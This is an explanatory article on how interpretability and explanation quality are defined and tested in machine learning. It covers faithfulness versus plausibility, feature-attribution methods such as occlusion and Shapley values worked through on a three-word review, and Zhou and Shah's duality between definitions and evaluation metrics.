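# How interpretability concepts are defined and tested in machine learning, and why each definition implies a test

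## Explanations of machine-learning models and what people mean by interpretability

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To build one that judges film reviews, engineers collect thousands of reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. A large neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, has billions of these numbers. Anyone with access can read them, but reading them doesn't explain why the network called a particular review positive. Researchers in interpretability, which many people call explainable AI or XAI, look for ways to answer such questions.

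The usual worry is that a model gives right answers for bad reasons. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, mention a skin-cancer detector that may work by spotting surgery markers in the picture. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needs care first would have taken that treatment away.

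An explanation can be a set of rules, a paragraph of English, a similar case from the training data, or a heat map over a photograph. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that feature importance was the most common type. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a word or a pixel, and a feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. An explainer is the procedure that takes a model and an input and returns the explanation. The explanation usually has to account for a single number, the model score f(x), such as the probability the model assigns to "positive" for a review x.

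There are hundreds of explainers, and different ones produce different explanations, so researchers need a way to judge which explanations are good. They have tried to do this by defining what an explanation is and by devising tests for judging explanations. Zhou and Shah regard these as the same activity.

### Four definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, start from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and define interpretability as the ability to explain or present in terms a human can understand. Because the definition depends on human understanding, people have to judge whether a model meets it. The definition does not explicitly require accuracy, so on a literal reading, a clear explanation that misdescribes the model might meet it.

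Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, and they give more space to when people need explanations. People don't need them for software that sorts letters by postal code, because the problem is familiar and long use has shown how well the software works. They need them when they cannot write down everything they want, such as a full list of the ways a complex system could fail, or a formula for fairness in lending. Interpretability is hard to formalize because people mostly ask for it when they cannot fully formalize their goals.

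Lipton had argued a year earlier that the word "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. Some authors use it to mean transparency, which Lipton divides into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if the training procedure is well understood, for example if there is a proof that it always reaches the same solution. Other authors mean post-hoc explanation, which is useful information extracted from a finished model, such as a heat map or a list of similar cases, that doesn't necessarily show how the model works.

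A single model can be interpretable in one of these senses but not in another. People often call linear models interpretable because these models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Their training is transparent in Lipton's sense, but nobody can simulate a linear model with a hundred thousand features, and even a single weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Lipton therefore asks anyone who claims interpretability to say which kind they mean.

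*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. On the counterfactual account that Miller reviews, C caused E if E would not have happened without C, so an explanation fails, however clear it is, if the decision would have been the same without the factor it cites. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision was good but may leave out how the system reached it.

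Miller surveys philosophy and psychology and concludes that people want explanations that are contrastive (they say why one outcome occurred instead of another), that give one or two causes rather than all of them, and that fit what the listener already believes. Two people who ask about the same decision may need different explanations, and both explanations may be correct.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that the field has confused explaining with understanding. Their example is a network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. Its classification can be deduced from the pixel values, all the weights, and the rule that the output is the most probable class. That deduction counts as an explanation by a standard that philosophers of science have used since the 1940s. Hardly anyone could follow it, but Erasmus and colleagues hold that complexity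 makes an explanation harder to understand without making it any less of an explanation. They define interpretation as the process of deriving a more understandable explanation from an existing one. They object to Miller's treating "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, and they take Lipton's several notions of interpretability as a sign of equivocation.

Their position depends on a philosophical choice that others reject. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as a process that produces understanding in a particular audience. Under this definition, the list of weights would count only if its readers understood something from it. They also collect seventeen terms that the literature uses more or less interchangeably, including "transparency", "intelligibility" and "sensemaking".

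Researchers still disagree about the vocabulary. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) cites a 2023 remark by Murphy that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will, but it offers a definition. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) lists the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question. In physics, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) ties interpretability to a model's inner workings. It also adds public code, documentation and the possibility of retraining the model, which are not in any of the four definitions above.

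Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, complain that existing definitions fail to describe how anyone could formally test for interpretability. They propose four conditions:

- The user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- The model keeps only the information that the task requires.
- The model's variables mean what the user's own concepts mean.
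- The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about.

They call the first condition essential but insufficient. It is also infeasible to check by brute force, because a complete check needs a table with one row for every possible input, and there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. The other three conditions are meant partly to shrink that table and partly to ensure that the user understands more than the outputs.

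The complaint is fair about formal tests but a little harsh otherwise, because the verbal definitions do loosely suggest tests. One can check a claim in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense by showing the explanation to people. Lipton's simulatability could be tested by timing a person who works through the model by hand. Miller's definition suggests changing the alleged cause to see whether the decision changes, and then finding out whether the observer knew it would. Testing the definition from Erasmus and colleagues would require two explanations of the same output and a reader to compare them. A model could easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

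### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. Many papers conflate the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. For example, engineers could train a network on explanations written by humans and then use it to explain another network's decisions. Its explanations will sound sensible because they imitate human ones, but they may not describe the other network's computation.

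Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If it doesn't, a persuasive explanation does more harm than a clumsy one. Lipton gives the same warning, using the example of university admissions officers who cite "leadership" or "originality" to disguise racial or gender discrimination. Miller, by contrast, says that when an explanation is meant to win a user's trust, persuasion could sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause. That may describe how people use explanations, but it would be an alarming standard for the judge's software.

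People are poor judges of faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need an explanation if they already knew how the model worked. They can judge only whether the explanation matches their own idea of how the task should be done. If it looks odd, the explanation method may have failed, or the explanation may correctly show that the model relies on something odd. An explanation that looks right can also mislead. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others on saliency maps, which are heat maps over the pixels of an image. Some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any model. A viewer who sees a neat outline of a bird may nonetheless conclude that the network relied on the bird.

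Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight misrepresents what mattered to the model.

The obvious remedy would be to compare each explanation with the true one. Zhou and Shah call this ill-posed, because the model's true reasoning is not available for comparison. At first sight that clashes with Erasmus and colleagues, who can write out a complete explanation of any network. Both are right, about different things. The full calculation is there for anyone to print. What is missing is an official short version of it, a statement such as "the word 'great' contributed 0.2", against which to mark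 somebody else's short version. (There are exceptions, chiefly models in which researchers have planted a mechanism that they know in advance.)

In the absence of a true answer, researchers fall back on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg find three of them behind the existing tests of faithfulness:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
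- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse any of the three, and counterexamples are easy to find. They add that any explanation shorter than the computation loses information and must therefore be wrong on some inputs, so a researcher who tries to prove an explainer unfaithful will always succeed. They therefore want the field to stop asking whether an explainer is faithful and instead measure how faithful it is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. They leave open how to measure this.

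### Three levels of evaluation, and what researchers do in practice

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who will use it, in their own work. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher counts errors. A good comparison is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. This kind of evaluation is expensive, and experts have little time.

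Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Lay subjects might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or say what would have to change for the output to change.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. It measures the quality of an explanation with a proxy, such as the number of features in the explanation, the depth of a decision tree, or the change in the model's score when some words are removed. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such proxies mainly after experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something people benefit from. They hope that the cheaper proxy tests and the tests with people will inform each other, and they list matching proxies to applications as an open problem.

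The levels measure how far a test is from real use, not how far it is from the truth about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation system would do well at the first level, the most demanding of the three. A formula at the third level, though remote from any user, may be more informative about faithfulness because it doesn't depend on human expectations.

Nauta and colleagues examined how researchers evaluate explanation methods. They searched the titles of papers from 2014 to 2020 at twelve large computer-science conferences, found 606 papers, and kept 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. Of the 312 that introduced one, 33 percent offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look right. About 58 percent reported a quantitative test, and 22 percent reported a study with users. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved experts in the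 relevant field, so application-grounded evaluation appeared in about one paper in twenty. Quantitative testing became slightly more common over the period, while the share of papers with user studies stayed near 20 percent.

A later count by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a much lower share. Of 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, 253 used terms that suggest human testing and 128, or 0.7 percent, had done some. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts, whereas Nauta and colleagues read the main text of each paper. Suh and colleagues would therefore miss a paper that describes its user study only in the body, so the 0.7 percent is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate. They observe that even a tenfold error would leave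 the share at 7 percent. They also found that many of the studies did little more than ask people whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no.

Nauta and colleagues divide explanation quality into twelve properties. They separate correctness, their word for faithfulness, from coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe (roughly, plausibility). Most papers with a quantitative test measured only one or two of the twelve. Those that measured just one often measured coherence, the property that can mislead most easily.

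Two papers that report the same property may have measured different things. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected the formulas used to measure properties of explanations and found that authors often use one name for several formulas, or several names for the same formula. Some authors call robustness "stability", and others call it "fidelity", a word that elsewhere means faithfulness. One formula for robustness takes the largest change in the explanation when the input moves a little, another divides that change by the distance moved, and a third takes the average change. An explainer with a few isolated jumps scores badly on the first and may score well on the third. Subhash and colleagues reduce the formulas to four main families: robustness, faithfulness, complexity, and homogeneity, which asks whether explanations are equally good for different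 groups of people. A reader has to look up the formula to know what a paper means by calling an explainer "robust" or "faithful".

### Six ways to say which word mattered

The same trouble affects the explainers themselves, because "contribution" has no single meaning either. Six feature attributions recur in the literature, and each gives the word a different sense:

- The gradient measures how fast the model score changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. (For a word, the change is in the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.)
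- Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual input.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the input, each with a little random noise.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input and reports the coefficients.
- Occlusion removes one feature, leaves the rest in place, and reports how far the score falls.
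- The Shapley value, which the method SHAP computes or estimates, averages what a feature adds to the score over every order in which one could add the features.

A small invented example shows how much the choice matters. A review consists of three words, "great", "superb" and "watchable", and the model score is the probability that the review is positive. Deleting words produces eight possible inputs:

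| Words present | Model score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| great | 0.82 |
| superb | 0.80 |
| watchable | 0.60 |
| great, superb | 0.85 |
| great, watchable | 0.92 |
| superb, watchable | 0.93 |
| all three | 0.95 |

Occlusion uses only the last four rows. Removing "great" lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.93, so "great" gets an importance of 0.02. Removing "superb" instead lowers the score to 0.92, which gives 0.03, and removing "watchable" lowers it to 0.85, which gives 0.10. By this measure, "watchable" is the most important word in the review and "great" is the least important.

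The Shapley value uses all eight rows. Start with no words and add them one at a time, and credit each word with the rise in the score at the moment it arrives. Three words can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | great | superb | watchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, superb, watchable | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| great, watchable, superb | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| superb, great, watchable | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
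| superb, watchable, great | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| watchable, great, superb | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| watchable, superb, great | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.105 |

Now "great" comes first, "superb" second and "watchable" last, the reverse of the occlusion order. The gap between "great" and "superb" is tiny under both methods, so their order matters little, but the move of "watchable" from first to last is substantial. The Shapley values add up to 0.45, the full difference between the model's outputs for the empty review and the complete one. The occlusion values add up to only 0.15, so most of that difference is not attributed to any word.

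The cause is redundancy. "Great" and "superb" have nearly the same effect, so occlusion measures almost no change when only one is removed. Zhou and Shah make this point with a very similar sentence, in which a film is "great, superb and beautiful" and no single deletion can change the verdict. "Watchable" has a smaller effect, but neither of the other words fully replaces it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the assumption of independent contributions fails because "superb" adds 0.30 to an empty review but 0.03 to one that already contains "great", and a single number per word cannot record both values.

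Which order is right depends on the question. "Great" on its own raises the score far more than "watchable" does, which favors the Shapley order. But if someone wants to know which single word's removal would lower the score most, the answer is "watchable", as occlusion shows. More data would not settle the disagreement, because the first table already lists the model's score for every combination of the three words.

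## How a test becomes a definition and a definition becomes a test

A researcher choosing between the Shapley order and the occlusion order will usually use a metric, a formula that scores explanations. Under any metric, one explanation (or several tied ones) scores highest for a given model and input, so anyone who adopts the metric has in effect adopted that explanation, even if nobody has worked out what it is.

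Zhou and Shah describe the usual routine, in which a researcher chooses a notion of importance, builds an explainer around it, compares it with older explainers on a popular metric, and claims that the new one is better. They observe that if the metric really measures quality, the researcher could have found a good explanation more directly by searching for the one that scores best.

### The argument in both directions

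Write m(x, e) for the score that a metric gives to an explanation e of an input x, with higher scores better. If x is a text of L words, a feature attribution is a list of L numbers. An explanation e* solves the metric if m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every other list e. The search for e* needs only the input and the ability to run the model, because the metric itself uses nothing else. The test has then become a definition, under which the explanation of an output is whatever scores highest on m. (The trick fails for tests that use privileged information, such as a mechanism that researchers planted in the model and kept from the explainer.)

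A metric may define more than one explanation, because several can tie for the best score. It may also define none, if scores keep rising as the numbers in the list grow. The metrics in this section avoid the second problem because they use only the order in which the numbers rank the words, and a text's words can be ranked in finitely many ways.

The opposite direction starts from an explainer d, which returns the explanation d(x). Zhou and Shah turn it into a metric with one line:

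m(x, e) = −||e − d(x)||

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. For the three-word review, occlusion returns 0.02 for "great", 0.03 for "superb" and 0.10 for "watchable". That list is at distance zero from itself, so it scores 0, and every other list scores less. Any explainer can come first on a test that measures distance from its own output.

Zhou and Shah call the two directions together the definition-evaluation duality. In principle, any concept in the field can serve as a definition or as a test. In practice researchers have habits, which Zhou and Shah arrange on a spectrum:

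| Concept | Use as a definition | Use as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A classic explainer | None known to them |
| LIME | A popular explainer | Occasional: does a simple local model match the real one? |
| SHAP | A popular explainer | Occasional: does an explanation satisfy the Shapley axioms? |
| Occlusion | An explainer | Two less popular metrics |
| Robustness | Built into SmoothGrad | Common: do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
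| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Rare | The most popular metrics |

They admit that the placement is qualitative. They also name an exception at the bottom of the table, a 2017 method by Dabkowski and Gal. It explains an image by finding the smallest region that is enough for the prediction, or the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. They guess that few others tried this because the search seemed too difficult.

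### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two metrics at the testing end come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. For a rationale r, comprehensiveness is f(x) − f(x without r), the fall in the model score when the rationale disappears. Sufficiency is f(x) − f(r), the part of the score that is missing when only the rationale remains. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The name is unlucky, since a lower number means that the words are more sufficient.)

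An attribution gives every word a number and doesn't say where the rationale ends. DeYoung and colleagues therefore took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words in turn and averaged the results. They did not claim that these were the best possible metrics, and they hoped that others would improve on them. Zhou and Shah average over every step, from removing no words to removing all of them:

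κ(x, e) = 1/(L+1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top l words)], for l = 0 to L

σ(x, e) = 1/(L+1) × Σ [f(x) − f(only the top l words of x)], for l = 0 to L

Here κ is comprehensiveness, σ is sufficiency, and "top" means ranked highest by e. Subtracting σ from κ gives a single target, Δ = κ − σ, where higher is better.

The three-word review has six possible rankings, all of which can be graded with the model scores in the previous section. For the ranking "superb, great, watchable", the model's score drops by 0 when nothing is removed, 0.03 when "superb" is removed, 0.35 when "great" is removed as well, and 0.45 when all three words are removed. The average of these four drops is 0.2075.

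| Ranking, most important first | κ (higher is better) | σ (lower is better) | Δ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, superb, watchable | 0.2050 | 0.1700 | **0.0350** |
| great, watchable, superb | 0.1550 | **0.1525** | 0.0025 |
| superb, great, watchable | **0.2075** | 0.1750 | 0.0325 |
| superb, watchable, great | 0.1525 | 0.1550 | −0.0025 |
| watchable, great, superb | 0.1750 | 0.2075 | −0.0325 |
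| watchable, superb, great | 0.1700 | 0.2050 | −0.0350 |

A different ranking does best on each metric. To do well on comprehensiveness, a ranking must place both "great" and "superb" near the top so that both are removed early, because either one alone keeps the model's score high. To do well on sufficiency, it should place one of them first and "watchable" second, because "watchable" contributes something the other strong word does not.

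The κ and σ columns contain the same six numbers in a different order. Keeping the top l words is the same as removing all the others, so the sufficiency of a ranking equals the comprehensiveness of the reversed ranking. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) point out that the best possible sufficiency score therefore equals the worst possible comprehensiveness score (0.1525 here). Both equalities depend on averaging over every step, so they fail for DeYoung and colleagues' version, which stops at half the text.

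Δ therefore compares each ranking with its own reversal. The Shapley order, "great, superb, watchable", comes first with 0.035, and the occlusion order, its exact reverse, comes last with −0.035. These scores don't settle the disagreement between the two explainers, because they only replace one question with another.

### Two metrics that occlusion solves

Zhou and Shah also consider four other metrics based on the idea that changing an important word should change the output:

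- **Decision flip by the most important token** checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class.
- **Fraction of token removals for decision flip** measures how much of the text has to go, in ranked order, before the class changes. Lower is better.
- **Deletion rank correlation** checks whether higher-ranked words cause larger drops when removed one at a time.
- **Insertion rank correlation** checks whether the model score rises steadily as words enter an empty text, from the least important to the most important.

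Their first theorem is that occlusion solves two of these, the flip by the top word and the deletion rank correlation. Occlusion gets a perfect correlation of 1 because the metric compares each word's importance with the same drop that occlusion reports.

The decision-flip half holds only with a restriction. With two classes, the decision flips when the probability of the predicted class falls below one half. Occlusion puts the word with the largest drop on top, so if any single removal flips the decision, that one does. But Zhou and Shah's definition of the metric allows more than two classes, and a small invented case shows what can then go wrong:

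| Input | Class A | Class B | Class C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| Without word 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | A |
| Without word 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | B |

Occlusion on the probability of A ranks word 1 first, because removing it lowers that probability by 0.10, while removing word 2 lowers it by only 0.05. But only removing word 2 flips the decision, so an explanation that ranks word 2 first gets the full score and occlusion gets zero. The published proof shows only that occlusion's top word is the most likely to flip the decision, which is weaker than the theorem. An easy repair is to apply occlusion to the predicted class's lead over its nearest rival instead of to its probability. The paper's experiment has only two classes, so this gap in the proof does not affect its results.

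In the three-word review, three of the four metrics cannot distinguish between the six rankings. Removing any single word leaves the prediction unchanged, no ranking flips it before the last word is removed, and the score rises with every insertion in any order. The fourth metric, deletion rank correlation, has a single best ranking, the occlusion order, which came last on Δ. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines such reversals and observes that the choice of formula partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful.

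If deletion rank correlation measured the quality of explanations, nobody would have a reason to use any method but occlusion, which solves it. Zhou and Shah suggest that the metrics occlusion solves may be flawed, because removing one word at a time misses redundant words. They therefore ask whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove several words together, can also be solved.

### Searching for the best ranking

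The search requires a metric with two properties. First, the metric must be value-agnostic, meaning that it depends only on the order of the attributions and not on their sizes. A text of L words then has at most L! different scores, one for each order, which is 6 for three words but about 10^17 for nineteen. Second, the metric must be additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms in which term l depends only on the top l words. A program can then compare half-finished rankings by their running totals. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and their difference have both properties.

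Beam search exploits this. It tries each word in first place, keeps the B rankings with the best running totals, extends each of them by every remaining word, and again keeps the best B. B is the beam width. On the comprehensiveness of the three-word review, the search goes as follows, with running totals in brackets:

| Words ranked | Kept with width 1 | Kept with width 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | watchable (0.10) | watchable (0.10); superb (0.03) |
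| 2 | watchable, great (0.25) | superb, great (0.38); watchable, great (0.25) |
| 3 | watchable, great, superb (0.70) | superb, great, watchable (0.83) |
| Final κ, after division by 4 | 0.175 | 0.2075 |

With width 1, the search removes "watchable" first because that lowers the score most on its own, and it cannot undo that choice. With width 2, it also keeps "superb", which looks like a poor first choice until removing "great" as well drops the score to 0.60. For the difference Δ, width 1 is enough to find the best ranking.

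Beam search isn't guaranteed to find the best ranking, but finding it exactly takes less computation than checking all L! rankings. Each term depends on which words have been removed, not on the order of removal. A program can therefore score each subset of words once and build the best ranking of a large subset from the best rankings of smaller ones. For nineteen words that means scoring 524,288 subsets, which is a lot of work for one sentence but far less than checking roughly 10^17 rankings.

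For metrics that lack the two properties, Zhou and Shah suggest but do not test other kinds of search, such as simulated annealing. This method makes random changes to a ranking and gradually becomes stricter about which changes it accepts.

### What the search found on real sentences

Zhou and Shah tried beam search on RoBERTa, a language model that had been through further training to classify film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. The sentences average 19 words. They searched for the ranking with the best Δ, using a beam width of 100, and compared it with five standard explainers and with random attributions:

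| Explainer | Δ (higher is better) | Decisions flipped by top word (higher is better) | Share of words removed before a flip (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
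| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Beam search scores highest on Δ, as expected. More usefully, it is also fast. With a width of 100, it took 4.37 seconds per explanation on one graphics card, against 4.75 for LIME, the best of the standard explainers. With a width of 1, it took 0.38 seconds and still reached a Δ of 0.697. So the search is not too hard computationally, at least for short sentences.

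Its rankings also beat those of the other explainers on comprehensiveness (0.740, against 0.682 for LIME) and sufficiency (0.020, against 0.033) taken separately. Zhou and Shah read this as a sign that one explanation could be optimal on both. But the results show only that it beat these explainers, and in the three-word review no ranking is best on both.

A more serious worry is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. A ranking tuned to Δ might do badly on anything else. Beam search mostly does well in the other columns, where it needs the fewest removals to flip a decision and comes third on both of the metrics that occlusion solves. But these metrics are similar to Δ, since they also involve deleting words and checking the output, so good results on them are fairly weak evidence of faithfulness.

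Random attributions score best on insertion rank correlation. Zhou and Shah trace this to words that count against the prediction, such as "boring" in a review that the model calls positive. By convention these words go at the bottom of the ranking, so they enter the empty text first and push the score down before the helpful words push it up. A good ranking therefore produces a U-shaped curve, and the metric penalizes it for not rising steadily. A random ranking mixes the two kinds of word, so its curve rises more or less evenly on average. One earlier repair drops all words with negative attributions, but an explainer can then score well by lowering every attribution until only its top word is left. Zhou and Shah conclude that the metric is not a good measure of quality. They found the fault by looking at what the metric rewards, which is perhaps the best practical argument for their approach.

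The search might also exploit quirks of the model, ranking a word high only because it matters enormously in one strange fragment of the sentence and nowhere else. LIME and SHAP partly avoid this by averaging over many fragments. To test whether the search relied on such fragments, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks, so that words changed places, and scored the scrambled rankings. If it did, its scores should have collapsed. They fell slightly faster than those of other explainers on comprehensiveness and on the share of words removed, but were still the best when the noise had a standard deviation of four places. In another test, the beam-search attributions matched human ratings of how positive each word is more closely than those of every other explainer tested except LIME.

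All these scores depend on out-of-distribution inputs, and neither check addresses whether the model behaves oddly on sentences with missing words in general. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, used the beam search but first trained their models on texts with randomly hidden words, so that inputs with gaps resembled the training data. On SST, beam search scored 56.4 percent on their deletion-based measure and occlusion scored 51.6 percent. Occlusion occasionally did better on other datasets, which can happen because beam search only approximates the optimum.

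The beam width needed depends on the data. Edin and colleagues found a width of 5 sufficient on most of their datasets, but one collection of news articles needed 1,000. They suspect the cause is words that must be removed together before the model's output changes, which is also why the width-1 search fails on "great" and "superb". They run the search twice, once for the best possible score and once for the worst, and report where an explanation's score falls between the two. In the three-word review, a comprehensiveness of 0.205 is 95 percent of the way from the worst ranking's score to the best's, even though it looks low on a scale that ends at 1.

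A year before Zhou and Shah, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) treated finding the best set of words under each metric as a search problem. It gave every method about the same amount of compute. Its best method, which starts from random sets of words and keeps any change that improves the score, beat LIME by up to 20.8 points on comprehensiveness. Even random search, which draws sets of words at random and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so it is hard to say that LIME is good at what sufficiency measures.

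Researchers who work on images now routinely optimize such metrics. Their versions, called deletion and insertion, remove or add pixels or regions in order of importance.

- *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes methods that repeatedly add the region with the largest gain, much like a beam search of width 1. It notes that such searches can outperform ordinary heat maps when the metric is insertion or deletion.
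- *PhaseWin* (2026) makes the search faster by discarding unpromising regions early instead of rescoring all of them at every step.
- Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a second network to produce heat maps that score well on both metrics. Ordinary training cannot handle the sorting step, where a tiny change in a number either swaps two pixels or does nothing, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. Once trained, the network needs no search for each new image.

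### What the duality leaves open

Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who takes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the measure of quality has no reason not to use the beam search. That follows, but it doesn't show that anyone should measure quality this way. Zhou and Shah argue that the two metrics are by far the most popular, and that their quality can be "loosely inferred" from this. Popularity is weak support, since people used insertion rank correlation too.

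The problem is plainer in the other direction, from explainer to metric. If a researcher defines quality as closeness to LIME, LIME scores best by definition, so the result teaches us nothing about LIME. Zhou and Shah concede that such a metric is trivial and that using it to defend its own explainer looks circular. They offer the distance formula only to show that a metric always exists. Less circular tests can come from the ideas behind an explainer, such as LIME's local fidelity, but the duality doesn't provide them.

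Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, had already found the same circularity in ordinary deletion metrics. They note that a metric that deletes only one word reduces to occlusion, so it measures how closely an explainer resembles occlusion. They compared three explainers on SST sentences. When the metric deleted words, occlusion scored highest with 0.541, against 0.477 for Marg, an explainer that averages over plausible replacement words. When the metric substituted plausible words, Marg scored highest with 0.391, against 0.378. The third explainer, HEDGE, did not score highest on either metric, so Ju and colleagues wrote a version of the metric that blanks out the unimportant words, as HEDGE does, and HEDGE then scored highest.

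Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using such metrics to compare explainers. Zhou and Shah cite this work and draw nearly the opposite lesson, that a metric with a built-in winner can be a good source of explanations. The experiment supports Ju and colleagues' point that a win on a deletion metric may mean only that the explainer and the metric remove words in the same way. A deletion metric can still measure something precise about the model, such as how far the score falls when certain words are blanked out, but the result shouldn't be treated as a general grade for faithfulness.

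A definition of the right answer still leaves a choice of metric, because many metrics share the same optimum. Suppose the Shapley values of the three-word review are the right answer: 0.175 for "great", 0.170 for "superb" and 0.105 for "watchable". One wrong answer is the occlusion list (0.02, 0.03, 0.10), which reverses the order. Another doubles every Shapley value (0.35, 0.34, 0.21), which keeps the order and the proportions. By straight-line distance, occlusion is closer to the Shapley values, at 0.21 against 0.27. By rank agreement, the doubled list is perfect and occlusion is as bad as possible. Both metrics give the Shapley values the best score, though on rank agreement the doubled list ties with them. The definition determines only which answer should score best, so someone still has to decide which errors are worse. Because real explainers are nearly always imperfect, that decision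 determines most comparisons.

Metrics that look different may have the same optimal explanation. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, the attribution methods that are optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proves that a single explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once. The proof assumes an explanation whose scores, summed over any set of features, track the effect of removing that set as closely as possible, whichever sets one compares.

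The three-word review has no such explanation. Removing "watchable" lowers the score more than removing "superb" (0.10 against 0.03), so "watchable" must get the larger number. But removing "great" and "watchable" lowers the score less than removing "great" and "superb" (0.15 against 0.35), so "superb" must get the larger number. The theorem is correct, but redundancy is enough to make its assumption false. Guo and colleagues observe that the metrics often conflict on actual explanations, and they train a network to approximate the ideal.

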